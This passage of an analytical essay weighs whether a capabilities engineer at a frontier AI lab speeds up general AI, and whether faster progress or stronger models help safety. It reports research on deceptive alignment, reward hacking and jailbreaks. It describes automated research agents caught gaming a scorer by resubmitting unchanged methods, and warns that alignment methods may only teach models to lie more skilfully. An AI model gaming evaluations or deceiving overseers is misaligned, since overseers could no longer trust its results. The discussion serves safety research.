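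Companies can also learn from each other without papers. Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These customers probably include rival developers who train their own models on its models' answers. That share is roughly $2 billion of the company's nine-month revenue of $33 billion, though nobody outside the company can tell how much of it rivals paid. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, one that anybody can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Open-weight developers surely did some of that catching up independently. But an engineer who improves a model that her company then sells cannot assume that the improvement will stay within the company.

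A person can also have a larger effect by attracting investment. An impressive result can persuade investors to pay for more training, or persuade another company to enter the field. One expert said that jobs in fundraising and publicity do a lot for capabilities but teach little that is useful in safety research, and thought them likely to be bad unless the employee really trusts the company. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $59 billion at the middle of the range. Somebody whose presentation to investors raised the price by 1 per cent would bring in about $590 million, roughly five times what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2024. It is unclear how much sooner general AI would arrive as a result, since a company that already holds $131 billion may be short of chips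 or ideas, which take time to acquire even with more money.

Safety researchers can use some of the same multipliers. A published method for detecting deception in a model helps every developer who adopts it, and an alarming demonstration may bring people into safety research. The expert who listed the effects of capability work on other people's spending thought some capability work might also encourage alignment research, depending on how researchers present it.

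### When AI systems do much of the research

The calculation so far assumes that people do the research, which by late 2026 was less and less accurate at the frontier companies, at least by their own figures. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the three months to the end of September, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, not counting shares, since April. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September, or about one doubling a month. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on AI coding agents was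 also doubling roughly every month. In July, according to The Information, an OpenAI researcher said that the company's GPT-5.6 model was better at AI research than most human interns.

There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. Infobae pointed out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a single line or a large set of changes, or report how much of the code is used without human corrections. Anthropic warns that no third party has verified several of its operating figures. It also sells a programming agent, so the figures also serve as advertising. And an engineer who contributes 45 times as much code has not necessarily made 45 times as much progress, particularly if the agents write long programs to test ideas that fail.

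If the figures are even roughly right, the effect of one more engineer depends on what limits research. If AI agents do nine-tenths of the work and would do it just as well without her, her share of progress falls to a tenth of what it was, and her 53 minutes fall to about five. If instead every researcher directs a team of agents, and the company can run as many agents as its researchers can supervise, her output grows along with everyone else's. She still accounts for a ten-thousandth of the total, so the figure stays at 53 minutes. If computing power is the limit, her agents use capacity that a colleague's agents would have used, so she adds little unless she chooses better experiments.

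The important exception is work on the agents themselves. Anthropic describes a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of the company's business plan, since Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If AI systems do all the research and general AI is three years away, an engineer who makes those systems 1 per cent more productive brings it forward by almost 11 days. At one percentage point of risk per year, that adds about 300 in a million to the risk. Our engineer's job, making training runs more efficient, is similar, because a model that needs less computation can do more research on the same hardware. She would still be responsible only for the time until somebody else, or one of the agents, found the same improvement.

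Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that using AI to build its successors could be a considerable safety risk, especially if it speeds up progress, and expects its investments in safety to control that risk. Its agents already automate some evaluations and safety audits. One more safety researcher could therefore get much more done than her predecessors did, if she can pay for the agents. She might have thousands of them at a frontier company but far fewer at a non-profit on a philanthropic budget, so the same person's value to safety research may come to depend on who gives her access to computing power. Agents are likely to help least where nobody can easily check the answer. Somebody still has to decide whether an automated audit has missed a dangerous model, and a human who can do that well may become more valuable as the amount of automated work grows.

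## When faster progress might lower the risk or save lives

A researcher who brings general AI forward does harm only if an earlier arrival is worse. Some people argue that it is better, because general AI could protect humanity from other catastrophes, because it could save people who would otherwise die of old age or disease, or because building it now would make later progress more gradual. If one of these arguments is strong enough, *h* is negative, and our engineer would do good simply by speeding up AI.

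### Ending other existential risks

A superintelligence that behaved as intended could help people counter new bioweapons, avoid wars and foresee the consequences of large decisions. Until somebody builds one, humanity has to face those dangers without its help. Delay is therefore worthwhile only as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than it adds in other existential risk.

Humanity's chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until superintelligence is launched multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting another year raises this overall chance if the chance of a good launch grows by a larger percentage than the chance of surviving until then shrinks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits this break-even rule to a 2021 model by Binder. Suppose a launch today has a 50 per cent chance of going well, and other dangers have a 0.1 per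 cent chance of ending humanity each year. Waiting a year would then improve humanity's odds if it raised the chance of a good launch by more than 0.05 percentage points, which is a thousandth of 50 per cent. If a launch today had only a 10 per cent chance of going well, a gain of more than 0.01 points would be enough, because another catastrophe would take away a smaller chance of a good outcome.

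Toby Ord estimated these risks for the next hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020). He put AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, unforeseen technologies at 1 in 30 and other human-made dangers at 1 in 50. He put nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural dangers together at about 1 in 10,000. Excluding AI, the total is just under 9 per cent, or about 0.09 per cent a year if the danger is constant. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent, a year's delay has to reduce it by about 0.08 percentage points to break even. If the delay reduces it by a full point, as assumed earlier for our engineer, it removes about 12 times as much risk as it adds.

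Under this rule, if the risk starts at 10 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile for about 23 years, until the risk is just under 1 per cent. If research removes only a thousandth each year, waiting isn't worthwhile at all. So the argument for speed requires either that safety research is making almost no progress or that the other dangers are much greater than Ord thinks. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the other dangers would have to exceed 1 per cent a year to justify an immediate launch.

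Nearly all of the 9 per cent comes from technologies that are still immature, so the danger probably changes over time. If engineered pandemics become much easier to cause in 20 years, the case for having general AI before then is stronger. But Bostrom warns that systems just short of general AI could spread the ability to make more lethal bioweapons, so an engineer who speeds up AI may shorten the wait for protection but make it more dangerous. Governments could instead slow the dangerous biology directly, in line with the principle of differential technological development.

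### Dangerous states and dangerous steps

Some dangers grow with time, and others come from taking a particular step. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) used this distinction to ask whether faster technological progress endangers humanity. In their model, the hazard rate is the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time. Adding it up over all future time gives the cumulative risk, *X*, and humanity's probability of surviving in the long run is e^(−*X*).

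State risk is the danger of living at a certain level of technology. A world in which many people can make a deadly virus is dangerous every year, whether or not anybody discovers anything new. Suppose humanity has to pass through a 50-year period in which the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year. That period adds about 5 percentage points to the total risk. If progress were twice as fast, the period would last 25 years and add half as much. Permanent stagnation would eventually make a catastrophe certain, because even a small yearly danger adds up without limit.

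With pure state risk, a balanced speed-up of all technologies can't lower the chance of long-run survival. If advanced technology eventually brings the hazard rate close enough to zero, the speed-up gets people to safety sooner. If it never does, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that wealth may help, since richer people lose less by giving up some consumption for safety and have more to live for. The hazard rate may then rise and later fall as the economy grows. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists describe for pollution.

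The benefit is fairly small in their numerical example. Humanity starts with a 65 per cent chance of long-run survival and a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year. Advancing all technology by ten years reduces cumulative risk by about 0.011, which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain disappears if alignment researchers lose ten years as a result and each lost year adds even a tenth of a percentage point to the risk from AI.

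Transition risk is the danger of developing something new, such as switching on an AI whose effects nobody can predict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find no general answer to whether faster progress raises or lowers this risk. In their model, the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If progress doubles in speed and safety policy stays the same, the yearly risk is 2^ζ times as high but lasts half as long. When ζ is 1, the total risk stays the same, as in a game of Russian roulette with a fixed number of rounds. When ζ is 2, the total doubles, and when it is 0.5, the total falls by about 30 per cent. Only stopping before the dangerous step avoids the risk.

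Building general AI looks mostly like a transition risk, and the need for years of alignment research suggests a ζ above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which protection improves with calendar time, however fast technology advances. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by (1 + *t*)^−2, where *t* is the number of years from now. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14 per cent chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. This example resembles Soares's view that some alignment research takes a fixed number of years, whatever else people invent.

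In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases transition risk if that risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. The safest growth rate may then have an upper limit, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This result concerns technology as a whole. A government could slow general AI while speeding up vaccines, and the economy would still grow.

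### People who favour acceleration outright

Aschenbrenner had made the case for growth more bluntly in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, writing that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, applies the argument to AI, reasoning that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years rather than 20 exposes people to the risks for less time. It also repeats the point that rich countries can afford to spend more on safety.

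The ten-step argument works if each step takes people to a safer position and they can take it as carefully in six months as in two years. But if developers need two years to find out whether a step has gone wrong, then at six months per step they would take the next one without knowing. A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that speeding through the dangerous period probably stops being a good idea if the peak of danger is high enough. This is a good objection if people can stop before the peak, or if hurrying makes the peak higher, but it is mistaken under pure state risk, where a higher peak is a stronger reason not to linger.

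Trammell and Aschenbrenner distance themselves from the accelerationist view that society should never give up much consumption for safety, which their paper does not support. They think some reactions to calls for heavy AI regulation, such as one by the investor Marc Andreessen in 2023, might express this view. In their models, faster growth lowers risk partly because it brings strict regulation sooner, and they warn that the benefit may shrink or reverse when governments regulate badly.

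### The lives that delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.73 per cent, die each year. If general AI would soon cure disease and ageing, most of the people who die during each year of delay would otherwise have lived much longer. How much this matters depends on whether future generations count.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted the lives lost when technology is delayed, and showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, in expectation, a hundredth of it, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. The deaths during the delay are terrible for the people who die, but they hardly change the value of the whole future, because other people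 will live afterwards.

In 2026 Bostrom considered only people who already exist, taking the person-affecting view that nobody loses anything by never being born. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient whose heart disease would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance of success multiplied by 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below about 97 per cent. If the medical advances from superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

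The calculation treats extinction as the loss of 40 years for each living person. To someone who also counts everybody who would have lived later, accepting a 97 per cent risk looks absurd. The two views also differ on delay. The table applies the break-even rule to each view, using Ord's estimates for existential risks other than AI, and shows how many percentage points a year's delay has to take off the AI risk to be worthwhile.

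| Yearly cost of delay | AI risk now 10% | AI risk now 50% | AI risk now 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other existential risks (0.09%) | 0.08 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| Deaths of people now alive (0.73%) | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

Someone who counts only people now alive demands about eight times as much safety progress for each year of delay. If a 10 per cent AI risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, this person waits about four years and launches when the risk is between 6 and 7 per cent. Someone who wants to maximise humanity's chance of survival waits about 23 years.

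Bostrom's own timing models favour launching sooner than this, because they assume a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year to match 40 years of remaining life. That is more than three times the share of people who now die each year. At his rate, people in the example above should launch at once if the risk is below about 19 per cent. His assumption exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay, since most people alive today will die decades from now rather than at an even rate.

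He also considers the possibility that people may value their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. This preference lengthens the best delay, though usually to no more than a few years. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens it, because the old and the sick have little time left and poor people have less to lose. In most of his models, the best delay is under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

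Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly to general AI and then pausing before they deploy it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after they have the system, and to remain fast for about a year. In many of his scenarios, it is worth hurrying towards general AI to reach that period sooner. But our engineer can only help developers get there faster. If competition prevents the pause, her work brings the danger forward without the careful testing that was supposed to justify the hurry.

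The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticised Bostrom for setting future people aside and for neglecting what living people want. He thinks most people would find it crazy to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody builds superintelligence. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that he had left out the effect on humanity's long-term survival. He wrote in the discussion of the paper that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. Another reader gave that view substantial weight and argued that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical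 progress.

In 2025, participants in an online forum debated a round-number version of this view, under which society should slow AI only if each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. One participant objected that a society that accepted a 1 per cent risk every year in exchange for faster progress would probably be extinct within a century. The cumulative risk would be 63 per cent. Another replied that society would face this choice with AI only once, because few similar trade-offs between long lives and survival will arise after the transition to superintelligence.

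The same participant argued that even the one-point rule would justify far more caution than developers practise. The participant thought the rule would probably support a delay of about ten years before wildly superhuman AI, but not the very long pause that MIRI often discusses. During the delay, companies would use strictly controlled AI systems about as capable as top human experts, which might also reduce the number of deaths in that period. The participant gave only about a 7 per cent chance that society would spend and delay as much as the rule requires. Counting only present lives therefore supports capabilities research only if an extra year would achieve little for safety, and many worried researchers think it would achieve a lot.

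Others questioned whether general AI is the best way to extend lives, and one proposed spending the AI industry's roughly $200 billion a year on longevity research, which then received less than $10 billion. Someone replied that humanity is bad at turning money into medical progress on demand, so AI would probably do more. Another participant noted that a catastrophe in 2035 would also kill children born after 2025. Anyone who counts those children, but not people who would never be born, has to give extinction somewhat more weight than Bostrom's calculation does.

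### Using up the overhang

An overhang is unused computing power, money or know-how that would let AI capability jump once somebody uses it. Suppose that general AI needs a training run costing $100 billion, and that the largest run so far cost $1 billion. If companies wait until a breakthrough convinces them that the larger run will be profitable, they may raise their spending a hundredfold within a year or two. Society would then have hardly any experience with systems between today's and general AI. If companies have already worked up to $50 billion, they only have to double their spending. General AI comes earlier in this case, but people have longer to learn from systems slightly weaker than it.

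OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that many people at the company considered an early arrival of AGI followed by slow improvement the safest combination, partly because an early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang. Bostrom similarly argues that a badly designed pause, in which developers stop training models while chips and algorithms keep improving, may lead to explosive progress when it ends.

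One expert who answered 80,000 Hours thought that spending more on large models now could give the world more time with systems close to general AI. During that time, alignment would attract more attention and be easier to study by experiment, and institutions would have longer to adapt. But the expert thought the benefit was limited, because higher spending usually also pays for some research that removes bottlenecks to general AI, much alignment research doesn't need the most capable models, and the number of alignment researchers grows partly for other reasons.

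Another problem is that the supply of computing power isn't fixed. When AI companies buy more chips, manufacturers have more money and more reason to build factories and design better chips. Early spending uses up part of the overhang but also increases the computing power available later, so the most powerful system that anyone can suddenly build may become more powerful.

Closing a gap can also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. In another online debate, one participant imagined a world where an overhang was the only thing delaying general AI, so closing it would obviously be bad. The participant argued that closing a gap is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly close it anyway and closing it early wouldn't attract money or lead to further discoveries. Their ideal case was a button that completes half of all the remaining research at once and then stops research for as long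 as that half would have taken. General AI would arrive on the original date, and safety researchers would have years to study advanced systems, but real companies don't stop after an advance.

Know-how can form an overhang too. For a few years, only a small circle of users knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to work through a problem in steps. A critic of the overhang argument claimed that this had drastically slowed progress, because companies began training models to reason this way only once the method was widely known. A defender asked for evidence that the effect was drastic, and pointed out that early discovery also leaves less for developers to find all at once later. Neither had a measurement of how long progress had been delayed.

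The growth in spending since OpenAI's statement partly supports the argument. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's yearly rate of spending on computing and infrastructure grew about ninetyfold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. Another ninetyfold rise would bring it to around $3.6 trillion a year, far more than any company could pay, so in that sense the spending overhang is much smaller than it was. But spending grew about 4.5-fold a year, which is hardly gradual, and much of the money bought computing capacity that developers could use again after a pause. Anthropic also says that AI agents do much of its research, so capability could still jump without a similar jump in spending.

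Even if the argument is right about spending, it offers little support for our engineer's job. Companies use up an overhang by building larger models with methods they already have. She would instead make training cheaper, so every existing chip could do more, and any company that learned her method later could make a sudden jump in capability.

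## Whether safety research needs more capable models

An engineer who makes training cheaper may still do some good if safety researchers learn a lot from the resulting models. Defenders of capability work argue that stronger models are better to study, that they make better research assistants, and that some projects improve safety and capability together. These benefits count towards *b*, the good the job does in other ways, only if researchers could not have got them from a model that already exists or that somebody else is about to build.

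### Stronger models as objects of study

Some failures don't occur in weak models. A model that cannot plan, for example, cannot pretend to be harmless during training and then act differently later, a failure called deceptive alignment. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who ran a language-model team at OpenAI until early 2021, wrote that he expected most effective safety work to happen once people have systems much closer to being dangerous. Researchers could then study serious cases of deceptive alignment and of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. Stronger models can also be easier to understand. Researchers can interpret many of the features in a large image network trained on photographs, but they can make little sense of what a much smaller one learns from handwritten digits.

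Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, replied that researchers can already make progress on many neglected safety problems, whereas general capability is not neglected. Safety researchers can let the rest of the field build stronger models and then use them.

If the engineer brings general AI forward by 53 minutes for each year she works, as estimated earlier, she also gives safety researchers each new model less than an hour sooner. So she can't argue both that her effect on progress is too small to matter and that it will help safety researchers learn a lot.

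Even a large speed-up may give researchers no extra time with the models they want to study. Suppose a model capable of deceptive alignment would arrive in three years and general AI in six. A breakthrough that brings both forward by a year still leaves three years between them, but researchers lose a year of preparation. They gain time to study the weaker model only if the breakthrough brings it forward by more than it does general AI.

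Researchers outside a frontier company may be unable to examine its best models. They can join its safety team, negotiate access or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, none of which requires them to help build the next model.

### Stronger models as research assistants

AI agents can already do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten failures to fix, all measurable with public benchmarks. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). The study comes largely from Anthropic, which sells Claude Opus 4.8, the model used to run the agents.

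Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents then read each other's results and tried again.

The program scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance on three to five benchmarks. It combined the results using a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. It also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

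For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is some evidence that researchers can work on common failures using small models they already have, though the original models had only two to seven billion parameters.

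The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the humans could not. The agents' best result was also the highest of about 150, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. In a separate test, agents that started from a human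 idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Another of their experiments suggests that safety researchers may not need an assistant stronger than the model they want to align. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for a version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The audit covered only those ten failures, so the result does not show that Sonnet could align Opus in general.

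All of this work depended on a test that could show the agents whether they had succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks that are hard to check. For example, if a method stops a model from telling lies that researchers can detect, it may have made the model honest or taught it to lie more skilfully. Even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the research could make systematic errors on such questions that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned a system.

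Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts, but they warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They add that new or rare failures have no benchmark, and that it would take many long experiments to measure failures that appear only over days of work. Alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

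A stronger model might find errors that people miss, but people would have to trust it on questions they can't check. It would also help capability researchers, whose results are easier to score. Safety researchers may therefore gain more from better ways to check the work of existing agents than from the next model.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known project to improve safety and capability together is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. OpenAI's version of RLHF corrects this in three steps:

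1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model gives several answers to each request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score, *r*. It estimates the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 73 per cent.
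3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps it close to the model from step 1, because otherwise it might find strange answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He believed the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI involve people evaluating what a model does, but most researchers he spoke to thought such training was too expensive to be practical. He planned to simulate the feedback until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to collect it from people. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left, and some of its members began applying the method to products.

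OpenAI announced the result, InstructGPT, in early 2022. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

Christiano published his defence of RLHF the same month. He argued that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems until they have implemented basic solutions and seen how those fail. RLHF also shares technical parts with more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He thought the work had sped up AI only slightly, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and other people would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. He also thought delay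 would have created an overhang, since people would have gone on underestimating what models could do. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic replied to Christiano's post that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. The critic also said that Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, was the only other capability-focused company to have set up RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't realised how good language models had become. He also argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good even without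 him. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if somebody had warned him of its commercial effects.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the numbers. The critic estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size might bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed general AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money sped up general AI three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, because more of it went directly towards that goal, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

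The evidence about how much RLHF itself contributed is poor. OpenAI had trained one GPT-3 successor on human demonstrations and highly rated answers, and the next with reinforcement learning. Christiano thought the second was only modestly better, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards users, and the critic took this as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable. However, the critic was only guessing that Microsoft had not used RLHF.

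At the earlier illustrative rate of one percentage point of risk per year, three days add about 80 in a million to the risk, roughly what an average safety researcher removes in three years. Christiano could plausibly have removed that much between 2017 and 2020. Four weeks add about 770 in a million, roughly what an average safety researcher would remove in 26 years, though much of the responsibility for that increase would lie with the people who built and released ChatGPT.

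Whether RLHF was worth it therefore depends largely on how much it helps with harder alignment problems. Christiano concedes that most of its benefits would not be real if training on human evaluations cannot work for advanced AI, but he thinks such training has a good chance of working for modestly superhuman systems. Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. This argument is too simple, because developing a method sooner brings forward its benefits as well as its harms, and the two have to be weighed against each other.

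The history of RLHF only weakly supports building more capable models for safety research. Researchers applied RLHF to language models that OpenAI was developing anyway, and a safety team could have studied how RLHF failed on those models without turning it into a product.

### How to measure the boundary

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety researchers measure how much a new method improves a safety score and how much it improves general capability. Researchers should aim for a high ratio of safety gains to capability gains or, more cautiously, for no capability gain at all. For example, a model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by judging its own uncertainty better or by becoming more honest. Knowing more facts is clearly a capability gain, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on the other two. However, a project with a good ratio can still use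 up serial time that safety research needs, as in Soares's model.

Hendrycks and Mazeika later co-wrote *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether the field's safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capability. The team collected the results of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, and calculated the single score that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation among chat models. The researchers then ranked the chat models by this score and by each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means a safer result.

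| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY, used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (calibration error) | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
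| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues warn that a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress in safety, a practice they call safetywashing. They don't accept that capability makes AI safer overall, since more capable models also know more about weapons.

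These correlations do not measure capabilities externalities, because they compare different models. An externality is the change in a model's capability when researchers apply a safety method to it. Researchers might make a model more truthful without making it more capable, even though more capable models are usually more truthful. The correlations are more useful for choosing which problems to work on. If a failure becomes rarer as models grow, developers will probably reduce it without help from safety researchers. Failures that become more common, as sycophancy did here, deserve more of those researchers' attention.

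Later studies find a weaker connection between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that the absolute correlation between capability and misalignment fell from 0.45 to 0.16 when the sample grew from 21 to 40 models. Among models from the same organisation, the correlations between capability and safety averaged close to zero. After an adjustment for capability, the organisation that built a model accounted for between a third and just over half of the variation in safety rankings, depending on the measure. Developers' choices therefore seem to affect safety a great deal, even among equally capable models.

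The evidence on whether safety improves with capability is mixed for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) says that agents' safety and capability are only partially correlated, and that safety training reduced their vulnerability much more than growth in capability would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. No benchmark score can establish whether greater capability makes models safer, because safety also depends on who uses a model and for what. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the capability that lets a model teach chemistry can also help someone do harm.

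Even careful safety studies may do only half of what Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for. Chen and colleagues, for example, rejected methods that made a model less capable, but their check would not have ruled out a method that made it more capable.

### Criteria for a mixed project

One expert in the 80,000 Hours consultation, as mentioned earlier, judged capabilities work by whether it removes bottlenecks to general AI. By that test, aligning an existing language model raises little concern, because it makes the model more useful but hardly improves its understanding of the world, which many people regard as a main source of the danger. The dispute over ChatGPT shows that such work can still speed up general AI by attracting investment. With that added, the expert's advice and the measurements above suggest five questions about a project that might advance both safety and capability:

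- **Does it remove a bottleneck to general AI?** The expert advises against such work unless it clearly helps alignment or comes with careful safeguards. What the researcher would learn, or gain for her career, is not enough to justify it.
- **Could researchers learn the same thing from an existing model?** They usually can in theoretical work and in much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Experiments with debate may need a model that argues well.
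- **Would the safety problem shrink anyway as models improve?** If so, the project probably adds little to safety.
- **How much more capable does the method make the same model, for the same computing power?** Researchers should measure this alongside the gain in safety.
- **Who will find out about the results, and will they attract money?** Secrecy can prevent much of the harm, but it easily breaks down and may keep the method from other safety researchers.

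The expert recommends talking to other people before starting a project that aims at alignment but also affects a bottleneck. They think most of these projects should go ahead, because one project that isn't trying to advance general AI adds little to the work of the many that are.

Other experts would apply different standards. One thought that advancing capabilities is clearly good only if the advance follows necessarily from the most serial alignment research and stays private, and that few people can tell which research that is. Another thought the boundary was too fuzzy to guide most decisions, since several areas now considered safety research were peripheral a few years earlier. This expert also warned that a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of later misalignment or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. A third said that much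 of the most promising alignment work has implications for capabilities, but that capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident.

Our engineer's job does badly on these criteria. Cheaper training removes a bottleneck directly, and the job description lists no safety problem that her work would help solve. The company would also decide what happens to her results. If it offered her a place on a team that studies how people can judge answers they can't check themselves, she would have a much better case, even if that research also made the company's models more useful.

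## Whether careful people at the frontier make AI development safer

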